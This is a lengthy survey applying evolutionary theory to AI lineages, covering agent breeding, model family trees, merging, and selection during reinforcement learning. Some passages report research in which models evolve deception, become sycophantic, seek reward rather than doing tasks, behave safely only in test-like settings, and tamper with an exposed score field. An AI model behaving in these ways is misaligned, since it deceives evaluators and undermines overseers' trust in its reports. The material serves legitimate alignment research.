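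Deception can spread even if the reward for it is small, but it then spreads slowly. Suppose that capability contributes 10 to fitness and that two lines differ only in deception. If deception adds 1, the deceptive line grows from 1% to 99% of the population in about 96 generations. If it adds 0.01, this takes about 9,200 generations. These times follow from the growth rates and are not in the paper. The theorem describes where evolution ends, and people might change the fitness function long before then.

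The most doubtful assumption is that capability and deception are independent. If deception used computing power that a system needed for real work, a system might be unable to maximise both, and selection would favour a compromise. Conversely, the skills that make a system capable might also make it better at deceiving. Harris recommends basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, although systems could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests.

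### Present scores and later descendants

Wang and colleagues provide evidence that an agent's score is a poor predictor of how well its descendants will score. For the agents in their completed runs, they compared the score that each system used to choose parents with the best score among an agent's descendants. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44 for SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Even at 0.44, an agent's own score accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in its descendants' best score.

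Their own system scores an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. It adds up the successes and failures of the whole clade and tends to choose parents from clades with a high success rate. To test this measure fairly, the team left out the agent itself and the branch that contained its best descendant. The measure's correlation with later success was 0.51 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.87 on Polyglot. When agents with more evaluations counted for more, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.63.

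Part of the difference may be due to noise. The budget of 800 evaluations would have allowed only 13 agents to attempt all 60 tasks, so either there were few agents to compare or many of them had imprecise scores. Random error in a score weakens its correlation with anything else, and a clade's success rate has less of this error because it averages over more attempts. The comparison may also be biased in the other direction, because the systems chose high-scoring agents as parents more often, and an agent with more descendants has more chances of producing a very good one.

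The finding supports Harris's central point that long-run success is a property of lineages, but a lineage exponent describes growth over an unlimited future, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for the best single agent within a fixed budget. Choosing parents by clade also changes the fitness function, since an agent with a mediocre score can now receive more offspring if its descendants do well. To predict such a system, a forecaster would have to measure fitness by that rule, because a selection gradient calculated from benchmark scores would describe a system that chooses each parent by its own score.

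### Islands and archives as imposed niches

AlphaEvolve and its successors usually have a mechanism to keep the population diverse. Some use MAP-Elites, the grid from the Core War experiments. AlphaEvolve's grid can be based on features such as program length and complexity. Others, including the system in *CodeEvolve* (2025), use islands, separate subpopulations that exchange programs only occasionally. Gurkan and colleagues note that designers have combined language-model mutation with such mechanisms from the start and have treated convergence as a fault to correct.

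An ecological niche protects a type because its members compete less with other types, whereas an island or a grid cell protects its occupants only because the breeder has forbidden competition across the boundary. Suppose one island holds programs that score 0.72 and another holds programs of a different design that score 0.70. If the breeder merges the islands and allocates offspring in proportion to score, selection removes the weaker design, but it takes about 326 generations to raise the better design from 1% to 99% of a large population. In a population of 20, chance would usually eliminate one design within about 30 generations. Finding two designs at the end of a short run is therefore not evidence of a lasting split, even if the breeder used no islands.

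The loop that Zhang and colleagues used comes close to a test without niches. All candidates entered one pool and, apart from removing duplicates, the loop kept only those with the highest scores. With the more successful models, the search gradually concentrated in one region of possible solutions, while with the less successful ones it kept drifting among distant regions without improving much. New best scores were less likely when good solutions were spread over several regions. Nothing here suggests that selection was maintaining separate types, although the runs lasted only 30 generations and the team was not looking for branching.

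ShinkaEvolve's rejection of familiar code works differently from a grid, because a penalty for similarity can sustain a lasting split even on a fixed test. Take the two designs with scores of 0.72 and 0.70 again, and suppose that the breeder rejects a new program with a probability equal to half its own design's share of the population. When the weaker design is rare, its growth factor is 0.70 and that of the common design is 0.36. When the stronger one is rare, the factors are 0.72 and 0.35. Each can invade the other, and they settle at about 52% and 48%. (This simple rule is an illustration, not ShinkaEvolve's own.)

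As with a league, a developer could check for such a split by removing the protection, in this case by copying a finished run without its islands or grid. One copy would restart with 90% of one design and 10% of the other, and a second copy with the proportions reversed. If selection maintains both designs, the two populations should approach the same mixture. If the same design takes over in both, that design is better. If a different design takes over in each, the outcome depends on chance or on which design was common at the start. The developer should repeat each restart several times and keep the novelty rule in some of them, because removing it would also remove the frequency dependence that might have sustained the split.

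## Competition for resources among digital organisms and published AI models

Some software populations split into separate types without a breeder to keep them apart. The clearest cases come from Avida, a research platform in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. These programs are not AI models. Nobody chooses which programs reproduce, and those that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

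An Avida program can also gain energy by performing simple logic functions, which lets it reproduce faster. In earlier experiments, the reward for a function stayed the same however many programs performed it. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) instead tied the reward for each of nine functions to its own resource, which flowed in at a constant rate and shrank as programs used it. The population had no spatial structure and always contained 3,000 programs, so each new program replaced an existing one at random. Every run started from a program that could copy itself but perform none of the functions. The team varied the inflow rate over six orders of magnitude, with 25 runs at each rate.

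Diversity was greatest at intermediate resource inflows, and no run ended with more than six species. When resources were very scarce, no function yielded as much as it took to perform. When they were very abundant, one fast-growing specialist took over.

Chow and colleagues sorted programs into species by ancestry alone before comparing what they consumed. In one community of six species, each used more of at least one resource than any other species did. One specialised in a single resource, while another used five. The team then applied the invasion test to this community, which had evolved from a single ancestor, by checking whether a species could recover when it was rare. It could, and all six soon returned to steady numbers.

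### Why coexistence did not need small mutations

Avida violates the canonical equation's assumptions that mutations are rare and small. Programs had 100 instructions and an average of 0.5 mutations per copy, so about 39% of copies differed from their parent. For a population of 3,000, the conditions of Baar and colleagues require that far fewer than one copy in 24,000 be a mutant, even with mutation steps as large as 1. Most of Avida's mutations were harmful, which reduces the supply of serious competitors, but hardly by a factor of 10,000. Useful mutations often had large effects, because changing an instruction can give a program a function its parent lacked.

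Coexistence depends only on the invasion test, which works for mutations of any size. In an invented example, 3,000 programs each perform either function A, which uses 0.1 units of energy per lifetime, or function B, which uses 0.2. Each function draws energy from its own resource. Per lifetime, 1,500 units of each resource flow in, and a program can use at most 1 unit. If all the programs perform A, each gains 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 units of energy, while a lone mutant that performs B gains 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If all perform B, each gains 0.3, and a lone mutant that performs A gains 0.9. Each type can therefore invade the other, and the population settles at about 1,667 programs performing A and 1,333 performing B.

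With 6,000 units of each resource, every program has enough. A always gains 0.9 and B always gains 0.8, so A takes over. With only 0.05 units, a program loses more than it gains from either function, even if it has the resource to itself. The example has the same three regimes as the experiment, but a program switches from A to B in one jump, so there is no slope to measure.

The limit that Geritz and colleagues put on coexisting types also fits these results. In the experiment, the population affected a mutant's prospects through the levels of nine resources and through competition for the 3,000 places, so at most ten types could last. When resources are superabundant, their levels hardly respond to the population. Only the competition for places remains, and the limit falls to one. (This count is a calculation from the experiment's design, not a published result.)

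These results don't show that the populations passed through a branching point, because Chow and colleagues did not follow a continuous trait towards a singular point or measure the curvature of fitness there. They did trace ancestry. In a typical run at an intermediate inflow, the surviving lineages separated early and stayed separate, while many other branches appeared and died out. Occasionally a new species displaced two old ones at once.

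Chance also played a part, as the species divided up the resources differently in each run, with no obvious rule. A forecaster could therefore have predicted that several types would coexist, but not which ones. *Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013) notes that only a handful of studies had looked at how chance affects the outcome of evolution in such systems.

### Family trees of published models

Published AI models also have descendants, but people decide which models to copy and how to change them. Most of the available data come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and modify. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million of these models and builds family trees from tags in which uploaders name the model they started from. One model from IBM had 146 descendants over four generations,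 and some other lineages were nearly 40 generations deep.

To study inheritance, they kept only fine-tuned models and left out merges, which have two or more parents. They measured similarity from each model's metadata, which lists properties such as its licence, languages and task. They repeated the analysis on the models' documentation and got similar results. They did not compare weights or behaviour.

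Members of a family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But siblings were more alike, on average, than parent and child, which is the opposite of what symmetric mutation produces. Suppose that a child's trait differs from its parent's by an average shift b, plus independent variation with variance σ². The expected squared difference is b² + σ² between parent and child, and 2σ² between siblings. Siblings are closer only if b² is greater than σ², meaning that the shift they share outweighs the variation between them. (This is a simple illustration, not the measure that Laufer and colleagues used.)

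The changes had consistent directions:

- Licences differed in 15% of parent–child pairs. They moved from restrictive or commercial licences towards permissive ones and towards "copyleft" licences, which require derivatives to stay open. Some of these changes may have violated the parent's terms.
- Tasks differed in 23% of pairs. They moved from basic processing of text or sound towards translation and text generation, and then towards classification and reinforcement learning.
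- Descendants listed fewer languages than their parents, and more often only English.
- A child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivative models had documentation that described itself as automatically generated.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressures from markets and from developers' habits. In the Price equation, though, such differences between parent and child belong to transmission, not selection. If 30% of children switched from a restrictive licence to a permissive one and none switched back, 83% of a family would have permissive licences after five generations, even if both kinds of model had the same number of children. To detect selection, a researcher would have to compare how many descendants siblings with different licences have. This comparison would still miss some selection, because developers discard many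 models without publishing them.

The trees also depend on what uploaders declare. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) studies how to infer the tree itself, which could help check the tags, but it assumes that no intermediate model is missing. This assumption will often fail on a public website, because developers often keep intermediate versions private.

### How a new type arrived

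Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, are a good test of whether new types split off gradually. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) uses the same data to trace where these models came from. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunings of text-generation models, only 50 (0.2%) produced a vision-language model. Among fine-tuned vision-language models, 94.5% had a vision-language parent. About 60% of all vision-language models had no recorded parent.

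A few founding models produced many descendants. Among vision-language models, one model accounted for 28% of the recorded fine-tuning links, and the top three accounted for 49%.

This looks much more like designed specialisation than a split at a branching point. Developers had to take a large step, adding a component that processes images and training on pictures paired with text. However, the models without recorded parents are less new than they appear, because many vision-language models reuse a text model that the tags may not mention. Lasting coexistence is still possible after a large step, as Avida shows, but we lack evidence that each type would recover if it became rare.

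### What models compete for

A resource can maintain several types only if using it leaves less for others. Model files do not meet this condition, because one person's download does not prevent another's. Users' time, the tasks they want done, and the work and computing power that developers spend on fine-tuning are better candidates. A developer with the budget for one project usually has to choose a single base model, so only that model's lineage gains a descendant.

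Researchers already track some of the numbers needed to measure growth. *The ATOM Report* (2026) combines monthly downloads of models from leading developers with counts of their derivatives, ignoring derivatives with five or fewer downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) follows market shares over Hugging Face's recorded history and reports that the top 100 developers received over 90% of downloads before late 2022. Market shares over time can show which lineages are growing, but not whether a lineage is growing because it is rare or because it is better or newer.

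Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, tested the effect of rarity directly with the word game Scattergories. Players receive a letter and a category, such as S and "fish", and must name something in the category that starts with the letter. In the main version of the experiment, players who gave the same valid answer shared the point. Each simulated player chose one of two language models and a setting that controlled how random the model's answers were. The study compared six small open models on 25 combinations of letter and category.

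For a player without rivals, Llama 3.1 was the best choice, with 92% valid answers compared with 68% for Phi-3.5. When there were more players, most of them preferred Phi-3.5. Many of Llama 3.1's answers were wrong when it produced more varied ones, while Phi-3.5 had a wider range of correct answers. In every pair of models, each model kept some users once there were enough players.

A simplified version shows why neither model takes over. Model A always gives the same answer to a question and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 70% of the time, and each of its correct answers is a random pick from ten that A never gives. With two players, A scores 0.45 against another A but 0.90 against B, while B scores 0.70 against A and about 0.68 against another B. Each model can therefore invade a population of the other, and the mix settles at about 47% A. A would score higher than B on a benchmark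 that tests one model at a time.

Raghavan also had simulated players use four image generators to design app icons from a description. The player whose icon was closest to a hidden target won the whole prize. The generator that was best on average did not drive out the others. The total prize was fixed, as in a zero-sum game. But up to 20 players competed at once, so the argument against coexistence in two-player contests did not apply.

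These experiments cover only markets that penalise similarity. A programmer who wants to fix a fault loses nothing when someone else receives the same correct answer. Being common may help a base model if people make more tools and guides for it, which would make it harder for a rare rival to spread. Raghavan's simulated players chose among finished models, so the results show that different models can coexist but not that one lineage would evolve into two.

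### A service that separates from its own copy

*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* comes closer to describing a branching point. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) model groups of users who gradually move to whichever service makes smaller errors for them, while each service retrains on its current users. They prove that a stable outcome almost always assigns each group to a single service.

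They also consider a service that splits into two identical copies, each with half the users. If at least one group would prefer different parameters, this arrangement is unstable, and a small disturbance makes the copies diverge.

In a simple example, two groups of equal size are best served by parameters of 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared distance from the best parameter. A single service settles at 0.5. If it splits into two copies, and one happens to have 60% of the first group and 40% of the second while the other has the reverse, retraining moves them to 0.4 and 0.6. The first group's loss is then 0.16 at one service and 0.36 at the other, so more of its members move to the closer one. The services continue to separate until they reach 0 and 1.

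The services at 0.4 and 0.6 both do worse than the original on a test that weights the two groups equally, with an average loss of 0.26 instead of 0.25. A breeder who selected by that test would return both to 0.5. Users' choices drive the services apart because each group judges a service only by its own losses.

In this model, the total loss over all users never rises. This is consistent with the rule that a fixed landscape cannot split a population, because the total describes the whole market, including who uses which service, and not the score of a single variant. The direction of the split can depend on chance, as in the experiments of Henriques and colleagues. When Dean and colleagues simulated three groups of users and two services from the same balanced state, three different small disturbances led to three different divisions of the users.

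This is still not a branching point in the strict sense, because both services move by retraining, no rare mutant has to survive and spread, and someone has to create the second service. But developers routinely copy models, so the result plausibly explains how two versions of one model could drift into different niches without anyone planning it.

### What evidence would show a branching point

A researcher would have to observe the population before it split to distinguish a branching point from designed specialisation. Existing family trees record labels, but the theory applies to traits that can change by small amounts, such as a model's caution or the length of its answers. The researcher would give every model in a family the same test of this trait and weight each model by its use. Before a split at a branching point, the family should form one cluster that moves towards a particular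 trait value and slows down there.

At an evolutionary branching point, variants with slightly higher and slightly lower trait values should both gain users while they are rare, and later variants should move further apart. If developers instead designed two specialised types, the types would probably be far apart from their first release, and each might survive only because its developer kept paying for it.

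Market data alone can hardly establish this, because new models and price changes keep altering the competition. A platform could adapt the restart test used on evolved programs. It would offer mostly variant A to one group of users and mostly variant B to another, then let both groups switch freely and check whether they end up with the same mix. Each group would have to be large and separate enough for a variant's popularity there to affect its value, since a user who never sees other users' output may not care how common a model is.

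### When population theory applies to model lineages

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, sets out conditions for applying population theory to lineages of language models. The trait is the model's encoding, meaning which situations it treats as different and which it treats as the same. The conditions are:

1. Each model's encoding stays fixed while the model is in use.
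2. Fitness depends only on how well the encoding performs, and not on which other models are present.
3. Developers choose parent models with probability proportional to fitness.
4. Descendants inherit the encoding, apart from random changes with known probabilities.
5. Those probabilities depend only on the present encoding, not on earlier history.

Under these conditions, selection favours models that make the distinctions their tasks require. The second condition also fixes the fitness landscape, which rules out branching. The theory therefore cannot be used to study whether users and tasks would divide a population of models. It describes a population in which all lineages compete to be good at the same mixture of tasks.

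Dalla Riva tested the selection model on a population of very small language models and found a weak but persistent fall in average error. Of the changes, 96% fell inside the predicted 95% range, closely matching the expected random variation.

Dalla Riva considers the assumptions more plausible in such controlled populations than in commercial markets. Some departures from these assumptions matter little. Deliberate engineering and borrowing between companies may only speed up the search for the same result, and a fixed landscape may remain a good local approximation if frequency dependence is mild. The theory fails if the mix of competitors changes which model is fittest, if the tasks change quickly, or if developers change their goals. The first of these happened in Raghavan's word game, where the better model depended on the number of players.

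### One model can fill several niches

A language model can write code for one user and poetry for the next because its output depends on the prompt, whereas an animal with a beak for large seeds cannot switch to a smaller beak for its next meal. Dalla Riva shows more precisely that a model with frozen weights is a single fixed function of its context. This is also true of mixture-of-experts models, which send different inputs through different parts of the network, so selection still acts on the whole model.

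This weakens the pressure to split. In the example with preferred values of 0 and 1, a model that could tell which group was asking would give each its preferred answer. Every group would then be at its optimum, which would remove the instability that Dean and colleagues proved. Two copies might still diverge by chance, but nothing would drive them to specialise.

This flexibility has limits. Dalla Riva shows that if the weights treat two situations identically in every context, no prompt can make the model distinguish them. A specialist with different weights could then have an advantage. Cost may also favour specialists, because a small model that does one task well can be cheaper to run than a large one that does everything. The limited resource would then be the computing budget. Fine-tuning a separate version for each task does not meet Dalla Riva's first condition, because the encoding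 changes from task to task.

### Merging can undo a split

Developers can also combine branches, usually by averaging the weights of two models. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) treats this as the counterpart of sexual recombination. Laufer and colleagues found merges much rarer than other ways of deriving a model, but Cebrian counted 11,594 merge links from text-generation parents, about half the number of fine-tuning links. A single merged model can account for several merge links.

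Merged models can outperform their parents, whereas the offspring of two biological branches tend to do badly. Gilestro trained three specialists from one base model, each on a different kind of puzzle, and averaged the small sets of weights that training had added. With a base of 0.5 billion weights, the merged model's overall accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialist. With 7 billion, the figures were 0.87 and 0.81. Only the merged models were competent at every kind of puzzle. If users could choose such a model, the specialists would lose the niches that kept them distinct.

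On harder tasks, averaging produced a merged model with an overall accuracy of 0.41, the same as the best specialist's. Routing, which sends each question to the right specialist, reached 0.50. It keeps the models separate but presents them to users as one service, so their survival depends on the operator's rule rather than on competition between them.

Gilestro found that forcing models to merge repeatedly reduced their accuracy. The experiment followed three lineages for six generations, with each lineage learning one new skill per generation. Lineages that had to merge with each other every generation ended with an accuracy of 0.27, while those that never merged reached 0.80. Lineages that could reject a merge if it did not improve on the parent reached 0.79. They rejected merges increasingly often over the generations, even when a potential partner still had skills they lacked.

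Gilestro then tested what makes two lineages unable to merge. Further training on different tasks did not prevent merging. In one test, the merged model's accuracy on the specialists' separate tasks rose from 0.76 to 0.95 when the specialists trained for 12 passes through their data instead of one. Conflicting answers to the same questions did prevent merging. In small image classifiers, the merged model's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03 as the share of classes with conflicting labels increased. However, conflict does not explain when the repeated merging failed, because moving the conflicting skills to earlier or later generations did not move the collapse with them.

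The two forces against a split probably both fail when users want different answers to prompts that look the same. A single model cannot match its answer to the user, and a merged model cannot satisfy both groups. In the two-service example, averaging the parameters 0 and 1 gives 0.5, the point where the services began to diverge. Branches that answer the same prompts differently are therefore the most likely to last, while models that specialize in different kinds of question are easier to combine.

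A developer can look for such conflicts before merging by putting the same questions to both models. Across 39 pairs of specialist models, Gilestro found that mergers tended to lose more accuracy when the two models disagreed more often, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The distance between the models' weights had no detectable relation to how much accuracy was lost. The distance between two models on a family tree based on differences in weights may therefore not indicate how well they would merge.

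## Selection by noisy, biased and changing evaluations

Selection can also act within a single model. After pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The possible answers form a population, with each answer's probability taking the place of its number of copies. How this population evolves depends on the grader, whose scores may contain random errors, favour the wrong answers or change during training.

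### Answers as a population

An update multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor. By the Price equation, a trait's mean then changes by the covariance between this factor and the trait. The equation's transmission term is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it.

The analogy with separate models works best if the model stores an independent adjustable number for each answer. As *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes, some learning rules for such models follow the replicator equation, in which each answer's probability grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. Plain gradient ascent is different, because the model seldom samples a rare answer and so seldom reinforces it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this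 kind of process "rich-get-richer". Suppose one answer earns 1 and its only rival earns 0. Under the replicator equation, the better answer takes 1.5 times as long to reach 50% from a starting probability of 0.1% as it does from 1%. Under gradient ascent, it takes more than nine times as long. These ratios are calculated from the two update rules and are not a published result. The invasion test still gives the right sign for a rare answer's growth rate, but under gradient ascent that rate is closer to zero the rarer the answer is, so a good answer may be too rare to spread during a practical training run.

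The analogy fails in a real language model because all answers share the same weights. Reinforcing one answer changes the weights that produce all the others, whereas copying one network leaves its rivals unchanged. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, calculate this effect for small updates. Each answer becomes more likely when the weights move in a particular direction, and reinforcing one answer makes another more or less likely depending on how their directions overlap. An answer can therefore become more common even if the model never wrote it during training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI study whether developers can benefit from this by rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations and checking whether behaviour improves elsewhere.

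Answers also compete only with other answers to the same question, because an update does not change how often each question comes up. Suppose a model writes long answers about geometry and short ones about algebra, and gets algebra right more often. This gives short answers no advantage, because they never compete with the long ones.

Computations inside the network may be a better unit of selection than answers, since one computation may affect thousands of answers. The behavioural selection model, which Betley (2026) quotes in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, describes these computations as gaining or losing influence over the network's actions.

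### Traits that the reward does not target

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, looked for the same effect in reinforcement learning. They call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not target it but selection still makes it more or less common.

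Their first experiment used a table of 512 questions with 16 possible answers each. Every answer had a hidden quality, which set its chance of earning a reward each time the model gave it. Some answers also had a trait that did not affect the reward. The team varied how common the trait was at the start and how it correlated with quality, then trained the table for 2,000 updates with GRPO. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, even though the rewards were the same in every setting.

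Initial prevalence matters because selection needs variation. From the way the team constructed the trait, one can calculate that its covariance with quality is about four times as large when half of the answers have the trait as when 5% do. The rarer trait should therefore start to change about a quarter as fast, in percentage points. It also has a lower ceiling. If training continued until the model always gave the best of the 16 answers, a correlation of 0.5 would raise the common trait from 50% to about 83%, and the rare one from 5% to about 20%. (These figures are calculations from the design, not measurements.)

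The Price equation reproduced the trait's path exactly, as it must when a computer can enumerate the whole table. With a real language model, researchers have to estimate the covariance from samples, so the comparison at least tests whether the estimate is accurate enough to be useful.

Soubki and colleagues made this comparison for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights on arithmetic questions with four options, rewarding only correct answers. The prompts included a user's hint that was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a further set of runs had no hints. They then gave each model questions with wrong hints and measured how much more often it chose a wrong option when the hint recommended it.

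Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The others hardly responded to hints. With four options, copying a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing. To estimate the change in sycophancy at each update, the team sampled answers from the old model and calculated how much more or less likely the new model was to give them. Averaged over three runs, the accumulated estimates ended within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means the model always copies the hint.

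This sycophancy was less incidental than floppy ears, because copying hints was a good way to earn rewards in training. It also depended on weights shared across questions. Training rewarded the model for copying correct hints, and the habit spread to questions with wrong hints, where copying would never have earned a reward.

In another experiment, the team trained a Qwen model with 2 billion weights on school mathematics and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. Initially, five correlated with correct answers, five with wrong answers and five with neither. The team trained only the layers after the one they measured, so that a given answer would always produce the same features. The estimated and observed changes per update had a correlation of 0.98.

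These estimates require the updated model, so they explain a change only after it has happened, and Soubki and colleagues do not present them as forecasts. The initial correlations did give a rough forecast. Features that correlated with correct answers generally became stronger, those that correlated with wrong answers became weaker, and the rest mostly ended near where they started. But the features stopped changing after three to five updates, while training accuracy kept improving. Extending the initial trend over all 20 updates would have predicted far too much change.

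The weights themselves may be easier to forecast. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* found that the most important part of the weight change grew almost linearly in experiments with 13 language models and 10 training algorithms. Extrapolating the final update from an early part of training kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. However, linear change in the weights does not imply steady change in behaviour, because a trait can level off while the weights keep changing.

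### Traits that work in many environments

Predicting which traits will spread matters most for traits that could make a model unsafe. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a reward instead of simply doing the task.

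The likely reason is that updates in different environments add up for a general strategy but not for a local one. If a developer splits 1,000 updates evenly across 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 100 updates of practice, while a strategy that transfers perfectly gets 1,000. With 100 environments, the local trick gets 10 updates and the general strategy still gets 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model and adds that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. The rarer it is, the more environments this takes.

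Evidence from actual training is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught them that the model's grader favored one thing and another authority favored something else. Later versions followed the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The toy model is consistent with both results, since reward-seeking takes over only if training is varied enough, given its initial frequency. The toy model is therefore hard to test unless researchers measure the variety of the training and the initial frequency of reward-seeking separately.

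### Strategy collapse

Selection uses up the variation it acts on, and a model can lose useful ways of solving problems. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen and Phi models using five common methods, including GRPO with and without a penalty for departing from the original model. In every case, accuracy improved for a while and then dropped abruptly.

They attribute the drop to strategy collapse. A strategy is a group of answers that training updates strengthen or weaken together. In tests on mathematics problems, these groups roughly matched different solution methods. They prove that, for small learning rates and long answers, training very probably concentrates nearly all the probability for a question on one strategy. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to remain accurate. Training can therefore be expected to keep removing strategies until the model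 is no longer accurate.

The first theorem fits the rule that a fixed landscape maintains one type. The evidence for the second theorem is weaker. All the models the team tested, with 1.7 to 72 billion weights, had more strategies than the theorem requires, but the theorem sets only a lower bound, which is easy to satisfy. Losing variety also does not always lower accuracy immediately, as the GRPO runs of Ba and colleagues showed.

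A penalty for departing from the original model slows the loss of strategies but may not prevent it. With the most common penalty, KL, the best attainable distribution gives each strategy a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If two strategies start equally likely and earn 0.6 and 0.5 on average, they end at 73% and 27% with β = 0.1, and at 99.3% and 0.7% with β = 0.02. Huang and colleagues prove that a large enough difference in reward, relative to the penalty, can bring the model arbitrarily close to a single strategy.

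The KL penalty favours any strategy that has become much rarer than it was in the original model. Selection is therefore frequency-dependent, and in theory the rarer strategy never disappears. In practice, a strategy with a probability of 0.7% appears in only about 5% of groups of eight answers, so it has little influence on training.

The team's remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the model to try several strategies for each question and adds a term that balances their progress. They prove that, under certain conditions, every strategy keeps some probability. In their tests, accuracy was up to 13.4 percentage points higher than with other methods. As with islands and archives, the designers maintain this diversity, and it might disappear without the balancing term.

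### Random errors

Strategy collapse can occur even if every score is correct. Errors in the scores have other effects, which depend on whether they are random or systematic and on how the breeder turns scores into copies. (The calculations in the rest of this section are illustrations from standard formulas, not results from AI experiments.)

Suppose that a breeder keeps the highest-scoring fraction of a population, a method called truncation selection. Let V be the variance in true quality and s² the variance of a random error in the scores. If both follow bell curves, the survivors' average score is i · √(V + s²) above the population's average, where i depends only on the fraction kept and is 1.40 for the top 20%. Only a share V/(V + s²) of this lead reflects true quality, so selection raises true quality by

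i · V / √(V + s²)

If the error variance is three times the true variance, the square root is 2√V instead of √V, and the improvement is half as large. For example, suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points and the breeder keeps the top 20%. Without errors, the survivors are on average 2.8 points better than the population mean. With an error variance of 12, they score 5.6 points above the mean, but their true quality is only 1.4 points above it.

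Averaging four scores for each variant cuts the error variance to a quarter, which raises the improvement in the example from half of its error-free value to about three quarters. But with a fixed number of tests, a breeder could then evaluate only a quarter as many variants. If the breeder can run 100 tests and wants five survivors, testing 100 variants once gives almost the same improvement as testing 25 variants four times each.

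Under exponential selection, as in the model of Borghi and colleagues, a variant's number of copies is proportional to e^(k · score), where k is the strength of selection. A random error x in the score multiplies the variant's expected number of copies by the average of e^(kx), which is e^(k²s²/2) if x is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. If s is the same for all variants, this factor cancels when the breeder divides by the total. In a large population, such errors therefore don't change the expected direction or speed of evolution.

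It does strengthen drift, because it makes copying less even. The effective population size is the size of an evenly copied population with the same genetic drift. For N variants of equal quality, it is the square of the sum of their weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, or about

N · e^(−k²s²)

A population of 100 drifts like a population of 37 when ks = 1, and like a population of about two when ks = 2. Random error also makes branching harder. In Wakano and Iwasa's game, the minimum population for branching would rise from about 790 players to about 2,150 if ks were 1.

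Random error can still change the direction of selection if it is larger for some variants than for others, because exponential selection favours variants with more variable scores, as in the model of Borghi and colleagues. A breeder can reduce this advantage by averaging each variant's scores before applying the exponential.

### Systematic errors

Averaging does not remove errors that all go in the same direction. If a score is the sum of true quality Q(x) and a bias B(x), the selection gradient is the sum of their slopes. The canonical equation then predicts that x changes in the direction that raises the score, even if this lowers quality.

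In an invented example, x measures how confident a model's answers sound. True quality is −x²/2, so it is highest at 0, but the grader adds 0.4x, a bias toward confidence. A population that starts at −1 becomes more confident, and both quality and score rise until it reaches 0. After that, the score keeps rising while quality falls. The population stops at 0.4, where its score is 0.08 and its true quality is −0.08. More precise scoring with the same bias would only get it there sooner. Score and quality rising together early in a run therefore does not show that selection will keep improving quality.

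*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports similar divergences in four controlled environments. Language models learned to appear safe only in situations that resembled tests, to overstate their confidence in their answers, to copy text that automatic metrics rewarded, and to alter a score field the designers had left exposed. In some cases, the usual performance score stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove. Harris's theory likewise allows deception to spread even if evaluators reward it only slightly.

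Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an undesirable trait from the reward. The more closely the trait is tied to quality, the more the penalty slows improvement in quality. In the earlier example of correctness and length, where the steps had a covariance of 0.9, a penalty of λ on length makes length change in proportion to 0.9 − λ and correctness in proportion to 1 − 0.9λ. A penalty of 0.9 stops answers from getting longer, but it also slows the improvement in correctness by 81%. It would slow correctness less if the two traits varied more independently.

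A penalty can also introduce a new bias, because it applies only to what the grader detects. If a penalty for flattery catches only obvious compliments, selection favours subtler ones.

### An optimum that moves

An evaluation can be accurate at every moment and still change over time, for example because users' needs change or because the breeder replaces old test questions. Suppose that fitness falls off as ½ · c · (distance from the optimum)², where c is the curvature, and that the optimum moves at a constant speed v. If the mean trait is a distance L behind the optimum, the selection gradient is c · L. With a standing variance of V, the mean moves at a speed of V · c · L, so

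dL/dt = v − V · c · L

The lag stops changing when the population moves as fast as the optimum, which gives

L = v / (V · c)

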